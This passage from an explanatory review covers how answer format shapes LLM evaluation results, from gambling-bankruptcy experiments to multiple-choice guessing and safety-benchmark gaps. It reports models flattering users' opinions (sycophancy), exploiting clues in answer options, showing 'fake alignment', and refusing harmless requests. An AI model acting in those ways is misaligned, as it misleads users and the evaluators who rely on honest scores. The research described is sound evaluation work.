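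Because the instruction includes the best move as well as the goal, a model can follow it without calculating anything. An order to maximise expected value, without mentioning stopping, might have less effect. The first experiment provides some evidence on the effect of information alone, since a quarter of its prompts gave both the payout and the chance of winning. Among free-bet prompts with the same number of additions, the bankruptcy rate was 4.8 to 8.3 percentage points lower when both figures were included. Other additions easily outweighed this modest benefit. In the four models that Lee and colleagues analysed, the free-bet bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59.0% with all five.

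They also put an example game in the prompt, with either cautious or escalating bets. If models tend to continue a pattern of numbers, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspected in BioBlue, the escalating example should lead to more bankruptcies. There was a clear increase only for Gemini with free bets, where bankruptcy rose from 21% to 52%. A bookkeeping error in both examples made the escalating game look somewhat more profitable than it was, which may explain part of the rise. LLaMA went bankrupt in about 82% of free-bet games with either example.

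### Fixed stakes and menus of stakes

None of these experiments compares a free number with a list of numbers. In the fixed version of the slot machine, the model could accept one stake or stop. A menu would offer several stakes, such as $5, $20, $50 and $70, and the option to stop. If the menu appeared in every round, the model could change its bet after each loss and, based on LLaMA's results, might go bankrupt about as often as with a free number. The study gives no reason to think that replacing a free number with a menu would make an agent safer. Testing this would require a third version, with a menu that covers the same range of stakes and lets the model change its bet just as often.

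A second game in the study also shows that the effect of free bets varies with the task. In each round, the model chose among three risky investments and a safe exit. In the version for the open-weight models, the riskiest option had a 10% chance of paying nine times the investment, and the mildest had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times. All three lost 10% on average. The experimenters again either fixed the amount or let the model choose it up to a cap. With fixed amounts, the bankruptcy rate across all six models rose from 5.8% at $10 to 46.5% at $70. Letting the model choose the amount tended to prolong the game but did not sharply raise the bankruptcy rate at the same cap. Lowering the maximum would therefore do more to prevent large losses in this game than removing the free choice.

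### Newer models

The six models are all small or inexpensive versions from 2024 and 2025, and more recent models may be less prone to these losses. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They then estimated the sure amount that each model valued as much as the gamble. For OpenAI's full-size models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as perfectly neutral towards risk. A model that consistently maximised expected value would not bet on the slot machine at all.

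Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the response format between multiple choice, structured data and free text. The estimate did not change for Gemini 3.8 Flash and changed by 0.02 tokens for Grok 4.6, 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.43 for Claude Opus 5. Showing Opus 5 all the sure amounts together rather than in separate prompts had a larger effect, shifting the estimate by 1.46 tokens. But the free-text answers still expressed a choice between two options, so the experiment did not test the effect of letting a model name an amount. It also used single decisions with stated odds, while the gambling results depended on repeated bets and often on prompts that omitted the odds.

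In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), newer models repeatedly set their own stakes. They bet on a simulated season of English football with 120 matchdays and had to place at least one bet on each, although a penny was enough. Every model lost money on average. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and several models ran out of money in at least one run. These losses are not evidence that choosing their own stakes made the models bet recklessly, because there was no fixed-stake version to compare against and the bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5.3%.

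The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of a balance to bet if the aim is the fastest long-run growth:

f\* = (rp − (1 − p)) / r.

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar staked on a winning bet. For the slot machine, p is 0.3 and r is 2, which gives f\* = −0.05. Because the result is negative, the right bet is nothing. If the chance of winning were 40%, the formula would give 0.1, or 10% of the current balance, and a model would need to change its bet as its balance changed. Most of LLaMA's bankruptcies came when it was free to choose its bet size, but a model needs that freedom to play well in a favourable game, and a test with one fixed stake could not measure that skill.

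Agents that can choose the number themselves do so in very different ways. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents bet on football matches with a budget of $100. Gemini staked $84 on average. Grok staked more when it was more confident (a correlation of 0.85), while Claude tended to stake more when it was less confident (−0.20). Because the stakes are public, other researchers can recalculate each agent's winnings as if every bet had been the same size. This separates the quality of the picks from the size of the bets, but assumes the agents would have made the same picks with a fixed stake.

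## How a list of options changes what a test of ability measures

In a multiple-choice test of ability, the right answer is always on the list, so a model can pick it without being able to produce it. The model may guess, rule out some of the options, check each one against the question, or use clues in how the correct option is worded. A list can also lower a score by leading a model away from a correct answer it would have given without the list.

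### Guessing and elimination

Let k be the share of questions whose answer a model knows, and m the number of options. If the model picks at random on the remaining questions, it gets one in m of them right, and its expected score is

p = k + (1 − k)/m.

A model that knows 60% of the answers will score on average 70% with four options and 64% with ten by guessing the rest. It can do better if it has partial knowledge. Suppose the purchasing agent has to add $140, $155 and $190, and the options are $475, $480, $485 and $490. The total must end in 5, so the model can rule out two options without adding the numbers. If it can narrow every question it doesn't know to two options, its average score rises to 80%. With open-ended answers it would score 60% in all three cases.

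An evaluator can also solve the formula for k:

k = (mp − 1)/(m − 1).

With four options, correcting a score of 70% for guessing recovers the true 60%. Correcting the score of 80% gives 73%, because the correction removes the gain from random guessing but not the gain from ruling out wrong options. The correction can also underestimate ability, because if the wrong options match common mistakes, a model that makes those mistakes will do worse than a random guesser.

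Some examiners instead deduct 1/(m − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. If the model must answer every question, this gives exactly the same result as the formula for k, so it only changes the scale. A penalty can discourage guessing only if the model is allowed to leave a question blank.

### Working backwards from the options

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, use a geometry question from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. The task is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. Without options, a model has to solve w² + (2w)² = 125 to get a width of 5, then calculate the area as 5 × 10 = 50. If the options are 2,500, 2, 50 and 25, it can instead check whether 50 is correct. An area of 50 means a width of 5 and a length of 10, and 5² + 10² = 125, the square of the diagonal.

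A model can also work out its own answer and then choose the nearest option, which doesn't always help. Chandak and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The question asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The correct answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 joules per kelvin, found no such option and chose 3.2. Without options, it answered 2.89, which is also wrong but is the correct figure for the gas alone. That answer shows that Gemma left out the surroundings, while an evaluator who saw only the choice of 3.2 might suspect an arithmetic slip.

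### Clues in wording and position

In the nitrogen question, only the correct option lacked a unit. In a biology question that Chandak and colleagues found in the same benchmark, the correct option was much longer than the others. To see how common such clues are, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They then tested it on items not used in training. The last column below applies the formula for k to their results.

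| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy from the options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 46% |

MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, and the model saw neither the question nor the image. MMLU's questions come largely from exams for people, and it has the fewest clues of the five benchmarks. GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models are easier to tell from the correct one.

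The experiment shows that the clues exist, but not that models use them in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, above the 10% expected from guessing but well below the 41% it scored with the training. A model that also sees the question may not need the clues.

The order of the options can matter too. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and picks (A) whenever it is unsure. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, it scores 70%, the same as if it guessed at random. If 40% of the correct answers are under (A), it scores 76%. An evaluator can correct the average by shuffling the options, but the model's answer to a given question will still depend on the order. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) treats sensitivity to order as a separate measure from accuracy, since a model can do well on one and badly on the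 other. Evaluators can also remove the effect by showing each option separately or by changing the model so that it processes the list without regard to order.

### Options shown before or after reasoning

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) measures how much models gain from answer options by varying when the options appear. The researchers tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, some originally multiple-choice and some originally free-answer, and put the questions into both forms. In one condition, the model saw the question and options together and then reasoned. In another, it saw only the question and had to produce the answer. In a third, it reasoned about the question before seeing the options, then chose one.

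Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered without options. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Nearly all of these scored above 90% with options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without them.

Raman and colleagues raised each free-answer score by the amount that random guessing would have added, using the formula above, and nearly every model still did better with the options in view, so lucky guesses do not explain the gap. Picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Some of the rest came from clues in the options. Given the options without the question, the best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above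 chance.

In the third condition, the model reasons before it sees the options and then picks one. This works best for models that can pick a letter without reasoning again. All but one of those models did better when they could see the options from the start, even after the researchers subtracted what the models could get from the options alone. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is a good guide to how well a model answers open-ended questions if the model does all its reasoning before it sees the options. This is difficult to arrange for reasoning models because most start reasoning again when the options appear. Some models also worked out the right answer and then chose a wrong letter, so the researchers gave credit if either answer was correct.

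They also tried two common fixes. The first was a "none of the above" option, which replaced the correct answer in a quarter of four-option questions and a wrong answer in the rest. Most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower when they answered freely and then saw such a list than when they saw the full list from the start. But the option introduced a bias. When reasoning models saw a list without a question, they chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, apparently because they treated the prompt as a trick.

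The other fix was to use more wrong options and make them harder. Most models gained less from seeing only the options in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU. The results for the trained Qwen3-4B seem to conflict with this, probably because training can teach a model to use patterns that models do not use unprompted. Both experiments still found usable clues in the ten-option lists.

The gap of 30 to 40 points may be somewhat overstated, because a strict program graded the free answers. For instance, if a model gave extra digits and they were wrong, the program marked the answer wrong. All the questions in this comparison also had short answers that a program could check. The version of the study presented at ICML in 2026, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, adds that the wrong option a model chooses often reveals little about the mistake it made, as with Gemma's 3.2.

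### The same questions with the options removed

In a study of whether models can answer without visible reasoning, Lei and colleagues also compared answer formats on the same questions. They took questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and gave them to Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode off, in three forms. The model scored 77.8% when it chose from the original options, 52.6% when it had to produce the number, and 78.9% when it had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct.

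By the guessing formula, if the model knew 52.6% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score about 76% on yes-or-no questions, which is close to the actual result. It would score about 64% with four options and even less with MMLU-Pro's ten. Guessing therefore accounts for most of the yes-or-no gap but less than half of the 25-point multiple-choice gap. Explicit reasoning appeared in 90% of the model's free answers and 87% of its multiple-choice answers, so the model did not reason less when it answered freely. The comparison covers only one model, and results could differ with the thinking mode on.

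Average scores do not show how often options help on some questions and hurt on others. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark on long audio recordings, compares the two formats item by item for five commercial models. Graders scored the open-ended answers against a rubric and gave about 39% of them partial credit. Of all answers, another 21% were right in both formats, 15% were wrong in both, 19% were right only in multiple choice, and 6% were right only in the open-ended format.

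On one item, all five models picked the right moment in a recording from four timestamps, but none could name it without the list. On another, which asked for a summary, all five gave the right answer without a list, but four of them then chose a more dramatic wrong option over that same answer. The list usually helped, but a multiple-choice score can also understate a model's ability.

Agents sometimes score about as well on open-ended questions as on multiple-choice ones. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND asked seven agents, in both formats, which research software suits a given task. Many scored at or near 80% in both, though their scores could still differ by several points between formats. All seven did worse on a second set of questions that put the choice into a longer scenario, so the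 content of the question seems to have mattered more than the format. The agents may have had less need of a list of options because they could search the web for candidates themselves.

### Matching free answers to a reference

Without options, a person or a program has to judge whether a free answer is right. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model being tested sees only the question and writes an answer. A second language model then receives the question, this answer and a reference answer, usually the correct option from the original test, and decides whether the two answers mean the same. The second model does not need to be able to solve the question, whereas an LLM judge without a reference has to assess for itself whether the answer is right, which can be almost as hard as answering.

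To compare grading methods, the researchers used Scott's π, a measure of agreement between two graders:

π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e).

P_o is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The first test used Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems whose open-ended answers a program can check reliably. The table shows how well each method agreed with that program.

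| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of each option's text, without showing the list | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 matching to the reference | 0.98 |

Guessing alone does not explain why multiple-choice results agreed so poorly with open-ended ones. The model solved about 52% of the problems without options. If it had solved those same problems when given four options and guessed on the rest, agreement (π) would have been about 0.75 instead of 0.26. Judging each option separately gave an overall score of about 50%, very close to the true one, but was often wrong about which questions the model had solved.

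Chandak and colleagues then graded by hand about 800 free answers for each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science set GPQA Diamond. They kept only the questions that had a single correct answer and were clear without options, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. Recent models that graded by comparing answers with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, and even small models came close. Models that graded without a reference agreed less, mostly because they accepted wrong answers, and multiple-choice results agreed least with the human grades.

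The human graders also worked from the reference answer, so the comparison favours a method that does the same. If the reference is wrong, the humans and the matching model will both repeat the error. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that a multiple-choice result is a poor guide to whether a model would have answered that particular question correctly without the options.

On the selected GPQA Diamond questions, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20% and changed the ranking of several models. Answer matching cost no more overall than multiple choice, even with a large matching model, because the tested models wrote longer answers when they had options. They often solved the problem first, found that their result was not on the list, and started again.

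### The case for multiple choice and its repairs

A program that checks which letter was chosen will give the same score today and in five years, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Answer matching depends on a second model. Evaluators can now use open-weight models, which no company can withdraw, but they still have to agree on one. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving vague answers or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, since a model that does well only under answer matching would be suspect.

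Multiple choice can also cover questions that answer matching has to leave out. For example, a model can judge which of four legal arguments is strongest only if it can see all four. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they removed those that were unclear without options or had several right answers, and the law, psychology and history sections of MMLU-Pro shrank most. A test of free answers with one reference each would therefore contain a larger share of science and mathematics.

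Balepur and colleagues argue for reforming multiple choice rather than abandoning it. Their main objections are that the format cannot test whether a model can write an answer, does not resemble how people use models, and tests knowledge incompletely. They would prefer models to write and explain their own answers, as in many written exams. Where multiple choice is still useful, they recommend methods from education: written rules for composing questions, scoring that discourages guessing, and item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. These estimates help test authors find questions that separate strong language models from weaker ones.

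Other researchers have built tools for some of these repairs. *BenchMarker* (2026) has three strong language models answer each item without seeing the question and uses a majority vote to find items with shortcuts, which an author can then rewrite. But a model can succeed without the question for several reasons. For example, it might reconstruct the question from the options and then answer it from real knowledge.

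Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, lengthen the list to a hundred options so that guessing hardly affects the score. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 60.4%. The task is to find the one sentence with a Korean spelling error among many correct ones, and Lee and Son repeatedly redraw and shuffle the correct sentences. Strong results on short lists often weakened on long ones. The long lists also exposed a preference for early positions when models were unsure, so lengthening the list reduces the effect of guessing but makes position bias more important. The method suits this task unusually well because correct sentences are easy to find in large numbers. Writing 99 plausible wrong answers to a medical question would be much harder.

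### Questions that suit one format better

Which multiple-choice format works better depends on the question. *Models Know Models Best* compares two formats across 22 models and eight benchmarks. In one, the model picks the letter of an option, and in the other, each option is scored by the likelihood the model assigns to its text.

On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with likelihoods. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description, they averaged 34.4% with letters, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 70.8% with likelihoods. An evaluator who used only letters might conclude that these models were bad at predicting how everyday scenes continue, even though they had been trained extensively to continue text.

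The researchers also trained a small classifier to choose the format for each question. It raised scores when trained on the models' own results, while handwritten rules based on the questions' wording often lowered them. We should expect higher scores from a method that tries to pick the most favourable format for each question. These scores may reflect knowledge that a model failed to show in the other format, but they do not predict what it will do when a user chooses the format.

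### Training on several formats

Some of the gap between formats comes from training, and developers can reduce it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions. They wrote three wordings for each format, and a model had to answer at least two correctly to pass.

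GLM4-9B, an open-weight model, solved 12.1% of the items in all four formats before training and 19.6% after training on all four. Part of that rise could have come from the model learning more answers, so Liu and colleagues also looked only at items that it could solve in at least one format. Among these, the share that it solved in all four rose by 35% of its starting value. Rewriting about 30% of the training questions in several formats was often enough to produce most of the gain.

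Training on multiple-choice questions alone mainly improved multiple-choice scores and left consistency across formats largely unchanged. A higher multiple-choice score after such training therefore does not imply that free answers improved by the same amount. Inconsistency remained even after training on several formats, with GLM4-9B still failing in at least one format on four out of five items.

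## How safety scores differ between the two formats

A list of options usually raises a model's score on a test of ability, but it can lower the score on a test of safety because the list may include an unsafe answer that the model would not have written itself. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured the difference by presenting the same questions in both formats. The study's October 2026 revision replaced several earlier figures.

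### The same questions with and without options

In the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2 answered 220 items from five benchmarks. Each model answered every item twice in each format, once directly and once through a procedure in which three calls each received the whole question and a fourth combined their answers. This gave 4,400 evaluations in total.

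Three of the benchmarks test safety. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people in a short passage. The passage contains the answer in 28 of the 60 items. In the other 32, the model should say that it cannot tell, and if it names someone anyway, it may be relying on a stereotype. The sycophancy items test whether a model tells users what they want to hear. For example, a user expresses a strong opinion and asks for the model's view, and the model passes if it resists the pressure to agree. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a misconception.

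The other two benchmarks, MMLU and AI factual recall, are controls. AI factual recall asks for facts about language models, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers, averaged over the models and both procedures. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
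|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| AI factual recall | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

The averages hide large differences between models, especially on sycophancy.

| Model | BBQ, multiple choice | BBQ, open-ended | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Sycophancy, open-ended |
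|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 100.0% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 100.0% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 95.0% | 99.2% | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.2% | 97.5% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

On BBQ, the models score almost the same in the open-ended version. In the sycophancy test, GPT-5.2 ranks best when the answers are multiple-choice, but Opus 4.6 ranks best when they are open-ended.

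### Why the difference changes direction

Every model scored 7 to 11 points higher on MMLU when given the answer options, which include the right answer. Some of this advantage came from questions that made little sense without their options. Three of the 50 questions still referred to a list, and excluding those three reduced the gap among direct answers from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

A multiple-choice sycophancy question lists the answer that would please the user among its options. The open-ended prompt still indicates the user's view but does not spell out the agreeable answer. Gringras suggests this as one reason for the higher open-ended score, though the experiment did not test it. An open-ended answer can also partly agree with the user, in which case its score depends on how the judge treats partial agreement.

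Most of the gap on BBQ came from items whose passage contained the answer, where the score rose from 91.1% in multiple choice to 99.3% in free answers. On items without enough information, it rose by only about 2 points. Hedging was unnecessary on the first group, so the room to hedge in a free answer probably does not explain most of the gap. A classifier labelled 320 of the 600 free answers as hedging, which is exactly the number of answers to the 32 items without enough information. If these are the same answers, the models hedged only where they should have, but the saved results do not show whether they are.

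A small follow-up suggests that being free to hedge still affects safety scores. Gringras gave GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek ten open-ended BBQ items with an instruction to choose a person. The judge rated 8 of GPT-5.2's answers and 4 of DeepSeek's as safe, compared with all ten for both models without the instruction. But the items came from a set that was chosen using earlier multiple-choice results, not at random, and the judge still accepted some answers that declined to choose. More generally, according to *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), removing the chance to decline can make a model look less safe than it does in open-ended answers.

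### Two formats, two scorers

The experiment's main limitation is that the scoring method changed along with the format. For multiple choice, a program extracted the chosen letter and compared it with an answer key. For open-ended answers, Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as an LLM judge, with separate scoring instructions for each benchmark. Some of the 19.6-point gap on sycophancy may therefore come from the judge rather than the format. Separating the two effects would require using the same scorer for both formats.

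The controls provide some evidence that the judge was not equally lenient on every benchmark, since that should also have raised the open-ended scores on MMLU and AI factual recall. But the judge could have been lenient under one set of instructions and strict under another. The factual-recall control also has only ten items, so its true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −16 to +15 points.

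An agent based on Opus 4.6 also reviewed 30 open-ended BBQ answers for Gringras and found none that the judge had wrongly passed. No human repeated the review, and blinded human rescoring of the open-ended answers would be stronger evidence. Answer length does not seem to explain the sycophancy result, since sycophantic and independent open-ended answers were almost equally long on average.

Multiple-choice scores can also be wrong. An earlier post by Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a multiple-choice score of 83.0% on BBQ and a gap of 16.2 points between the two formats. The October revision raised the multiple-choice score, which was graded with a fixed rule and an answer key, to 94.3% and narrowed the gap to 4.8 points. The open-ended score stayed at 99.2%.

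Gringras describes how easily a rule for extracting answers can fail. In a side test of commercial agent software, the parser looked for a single capital letter and sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the chosen option. Two products scored 48 points apart on AI factual recall, but the gap fell to 15 points when the parser searched only for valid option letters. Llama 4 often reasoned at length before answering, which caused a different problem. Using the last answer marker in its text instead of an earlier one raised its measured accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%.

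### Counting refusals by keyword

The method of scoring free answers can matter as much as the format. The format experiment grew out of a larger study of scaffolds, which included 500 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench. A model should refuse 125 of them and comply with the other 375, which are harmless but which models tend to refuse. An early version of the study identified refusals by searching for typical words and phrases. Gemini 3 Flash later judged the same answers, as the original plan had specified.

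The two methods agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 answers (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The keyword classifier tended to count long explanations as partial compliance, even when the model was explaining why it refused.

This would have changed four of the study's five exploratory findings:

- The classifier showed DeepSeek becoming 14.2 points softer on borderline requests, while the judge found a change of 3.6 points in the other direction.
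- A fall of 28.6 points in a measure of exact agreement disappeared entirely.
- The share of intermediate answers that appeared to leak information dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%.
- The classifier suggested three distinct types of safety behaviour, but the judge confirmed them only for clear-cut requests.

The fifth finding held up. Both methods showed that one scaffold reduced needless refusals, by 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge.

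The judge's labels are also open to doubt. Opus 4.6 agreed with them on 94.7% of 3,451 rechecked records (kappa 0.86). In a check of about 50 answers from these two benchmarks, GPT-5.2's agreement with them was only 0.49, though that sample had unusually many long answers, which may be harder to classify. The judge is clearly a better choice than the keywords here, but the refusal rate still depends somewhat on which model is the judge.

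### How a scaffold can drop the options

A model may do most of its work in free text even when the evaluator chooses a multiple-choice format. Gringras found this in the main study, which compared direct answers with three scaffolds in 60,112 evaluations. The study covered the three safety benchmarks above and the refusal test, and added Gemini 3 Pro to the five models.

The first scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the second added a critic that reviewed the draft answer. Each lowered the pooled safety score, an average over all four benchmarks, by 0.8 points. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

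In map-reduce, the model first splits the task into smaller questions. Separate calls, known as workers, then answer these without seeing the original question. A final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and picks a letter. Gringras traced 150 tasks, 75 of which contained options at the start. The options reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of 148 second workers and 5 of 125 third workers. An evaluator who checked only the first prompt and the final letter would see an ordinary multiple-choice test.

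To find out how much the missing options mattered, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt with a note to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions this way. The last column gives the share of the loss that the change recovered:

recovery = (restored − map-reduce) / (direct − map-reduce).

| Model | Safe of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Recovery |
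|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For four of the five models, restoring the options recovered a substantial part of the loss. The note may also have helped, since it changed the workers' instructions. Making several calls probably did not cause the loss. In the format experiment, where every call received the whole question, the combined procedure gave 772 safe or correct multiple-choice answers out of 1,100, the same number as direct answering. For free answers, the combined procedure gave 837 and direct answering gave 843.

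The loss under map-reduce differs from the gap between formats. On TruthfulQA, open-ended answers scored higher than multiple-choice ones, but map-reduce lowered the score from 83.5% to 64.2%. The workers wrote free text, but no judge scored it, and the final call had to turn their answers to partial questions into an option letter. In the earlier post, Gringras wrote that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding". The October revision is more cautious and describes the lost options as a plausible cause of part of the decline.

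A simple programming error can have a similar effect. In the test of commercial agent software, Gringras's program loaded the BBQ questions without their answer options. The models could no longer choose "unknown", so their recorded rate of choosing it was 0% in every product. At first this looked like a large increase in bias. Gringras found the mistake only by reading the prompts sent to the models.

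### Opposite results on sycophancy

On the full set of 500 sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, which rose from 33.8% to 34.2%.

One possible reason is that the models split up the questions differently. Gringras searched the smaller questions for mentions of the user's politics, values or opinions, and found them in about half of Opus's tasks and a quarter of Llama's. Opus resisted the user in 18.7% of cases with such mentions and 46.0% of cases without them. For Llama, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Leaving out the user's views may have given the final call more independent material. However, the questions in which those views carried over may have been harder to begin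 with, so this comparison does not establish a cause.

Opus also gained the most from open-ended answers in the format experiment, at 32.9 points. A model that is much less sycophantic in free text can therefore become more sycophantic in a scaffold whose workers write free text. Evaluators have to test the combination of model and scaffold they plan to use.

Gringras also used Opus 4.6 as the main tool for building the evaluation software, which might have favoured the model in ways that are hard to detect. The pooled loss under map-reduce was still 5.6 points without Opus 4.6's results. Gringras recommends that another team repeat the study with software built using a different model.

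### Earlier comparisons

Two studies from 2023 reached conclusions that seem to conflict. The models they tested are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the studies' designs help explain the newer results.

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, gave 14 models matched open-ended and multiple-choice questions on fairness, personal harm, legality, privacy and social ethics. The safe option in the multiple-choice questions was typically a refusal from a well-aligned model, and the unsafe option came from a model whose safeguards they had bypassed. The models' safety scores averaged about 95% on the open-ended questions and about 51% on the multiple-choice ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 100% on open-ended questions and 96% on multiple choice, Baichuan2-13B scored 100% and 45%, and MOSS-SFT, a small model, scored 95% and 11%.

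Wang and colleagues argued that some models had memorised the style of a safe answer without learning what makes an answer safe, which they called "fake alignment". They first checked that the models could handle multiple choice by testing them on 100 science questions. The average was 76% with options and 82% without, a much smaller gap than on the safety questions. They then trained two models on the safe answers to the test questions. Both reached 100% in open-ended answers, but in multiple choice one rose only from 17% to 29% and the other fell from 11% to 7%. This supports their explanation, at least for these two models.

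The scoring rules probably exaggerated the gap. GPT-4 judged most open-ended answers, while a model passed a multiple-choice question only if it chose correctly with the two options in both orders. A random guesser would pass a quarter of these questions, and a model that always picked the first option would pass none. MOSS-SFT's 11% is therefore more likely to reflect a tendency to pick one position than a consistent tendency to pick unsafe answers. The second tendency would also give a score near zero, but it would be far more worrying.

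Wang and colleagues proposed the consistent safety score, which is the share of questions that a model answers safely in both formats. A good result in one format therefore cannot make up for a poor result in the other. However, errors in scoring either format affect the measure, so a model that fails only because of its position bias still gets a low score.

In the other study, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) introduced *SafetyBench*, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety, and tested whether the results predicted what models would write. They rewrote each of 70 difficult questions in two ways, one constrained and one open. One original question asked which of several actions would safely keep food from drying out in a microwave. The constrained version listed the same actions and asked which were good ideas, but let the model answer in its own words. The open version asked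 only how to keep the food from drying out. People then judged the safety of six models' written answers.

| Model | Open question, safe | Constrained question, safe | Multiple choice, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.4% | 75.7% | 78.6% |
| Baichuan2-chat-13B | 88.6% | 64.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 81.4% | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| InternLM-chat-7B | 78.6% | 54.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama2-Chinese-chat-13B | 78.6% | 48.6% | 44.3% |
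| Baichuan-chat-13B | 75.7% | 38.6% | 22.9% |

The multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.99 with the constrained answers and 0.91 with the open ones. This is compatible with the large gap that Wang and colleagues found, because a correlation measures whether models that do better in one format also do better in the other, even if all of them score higher in one. The order of the models stayed nearly the same, but their open answers were 13 to 53 points safer than their choices. The correlations come from only six models of very different ability, and the sycophancy results for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 show that the order can change.

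The gap may also be larger than on typical questions, because Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the models had got wrong in multiple choice.

People scored both written versions, so comparing them avoids the main problem in Gringras's experiment. Models still gave safe answers 16 to 37 points more often when the question did not list the possible actions. For most models, the constrained scores were also close to the multiple-choice scores, so seeing the unsafe suggestions seems to have mattered more than having to pick a letter. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the models tended to avoid those suggestions when answering the open question. A user who asks directly about a dangerous idea would still get the less safe answers.

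## When each format resembles real use

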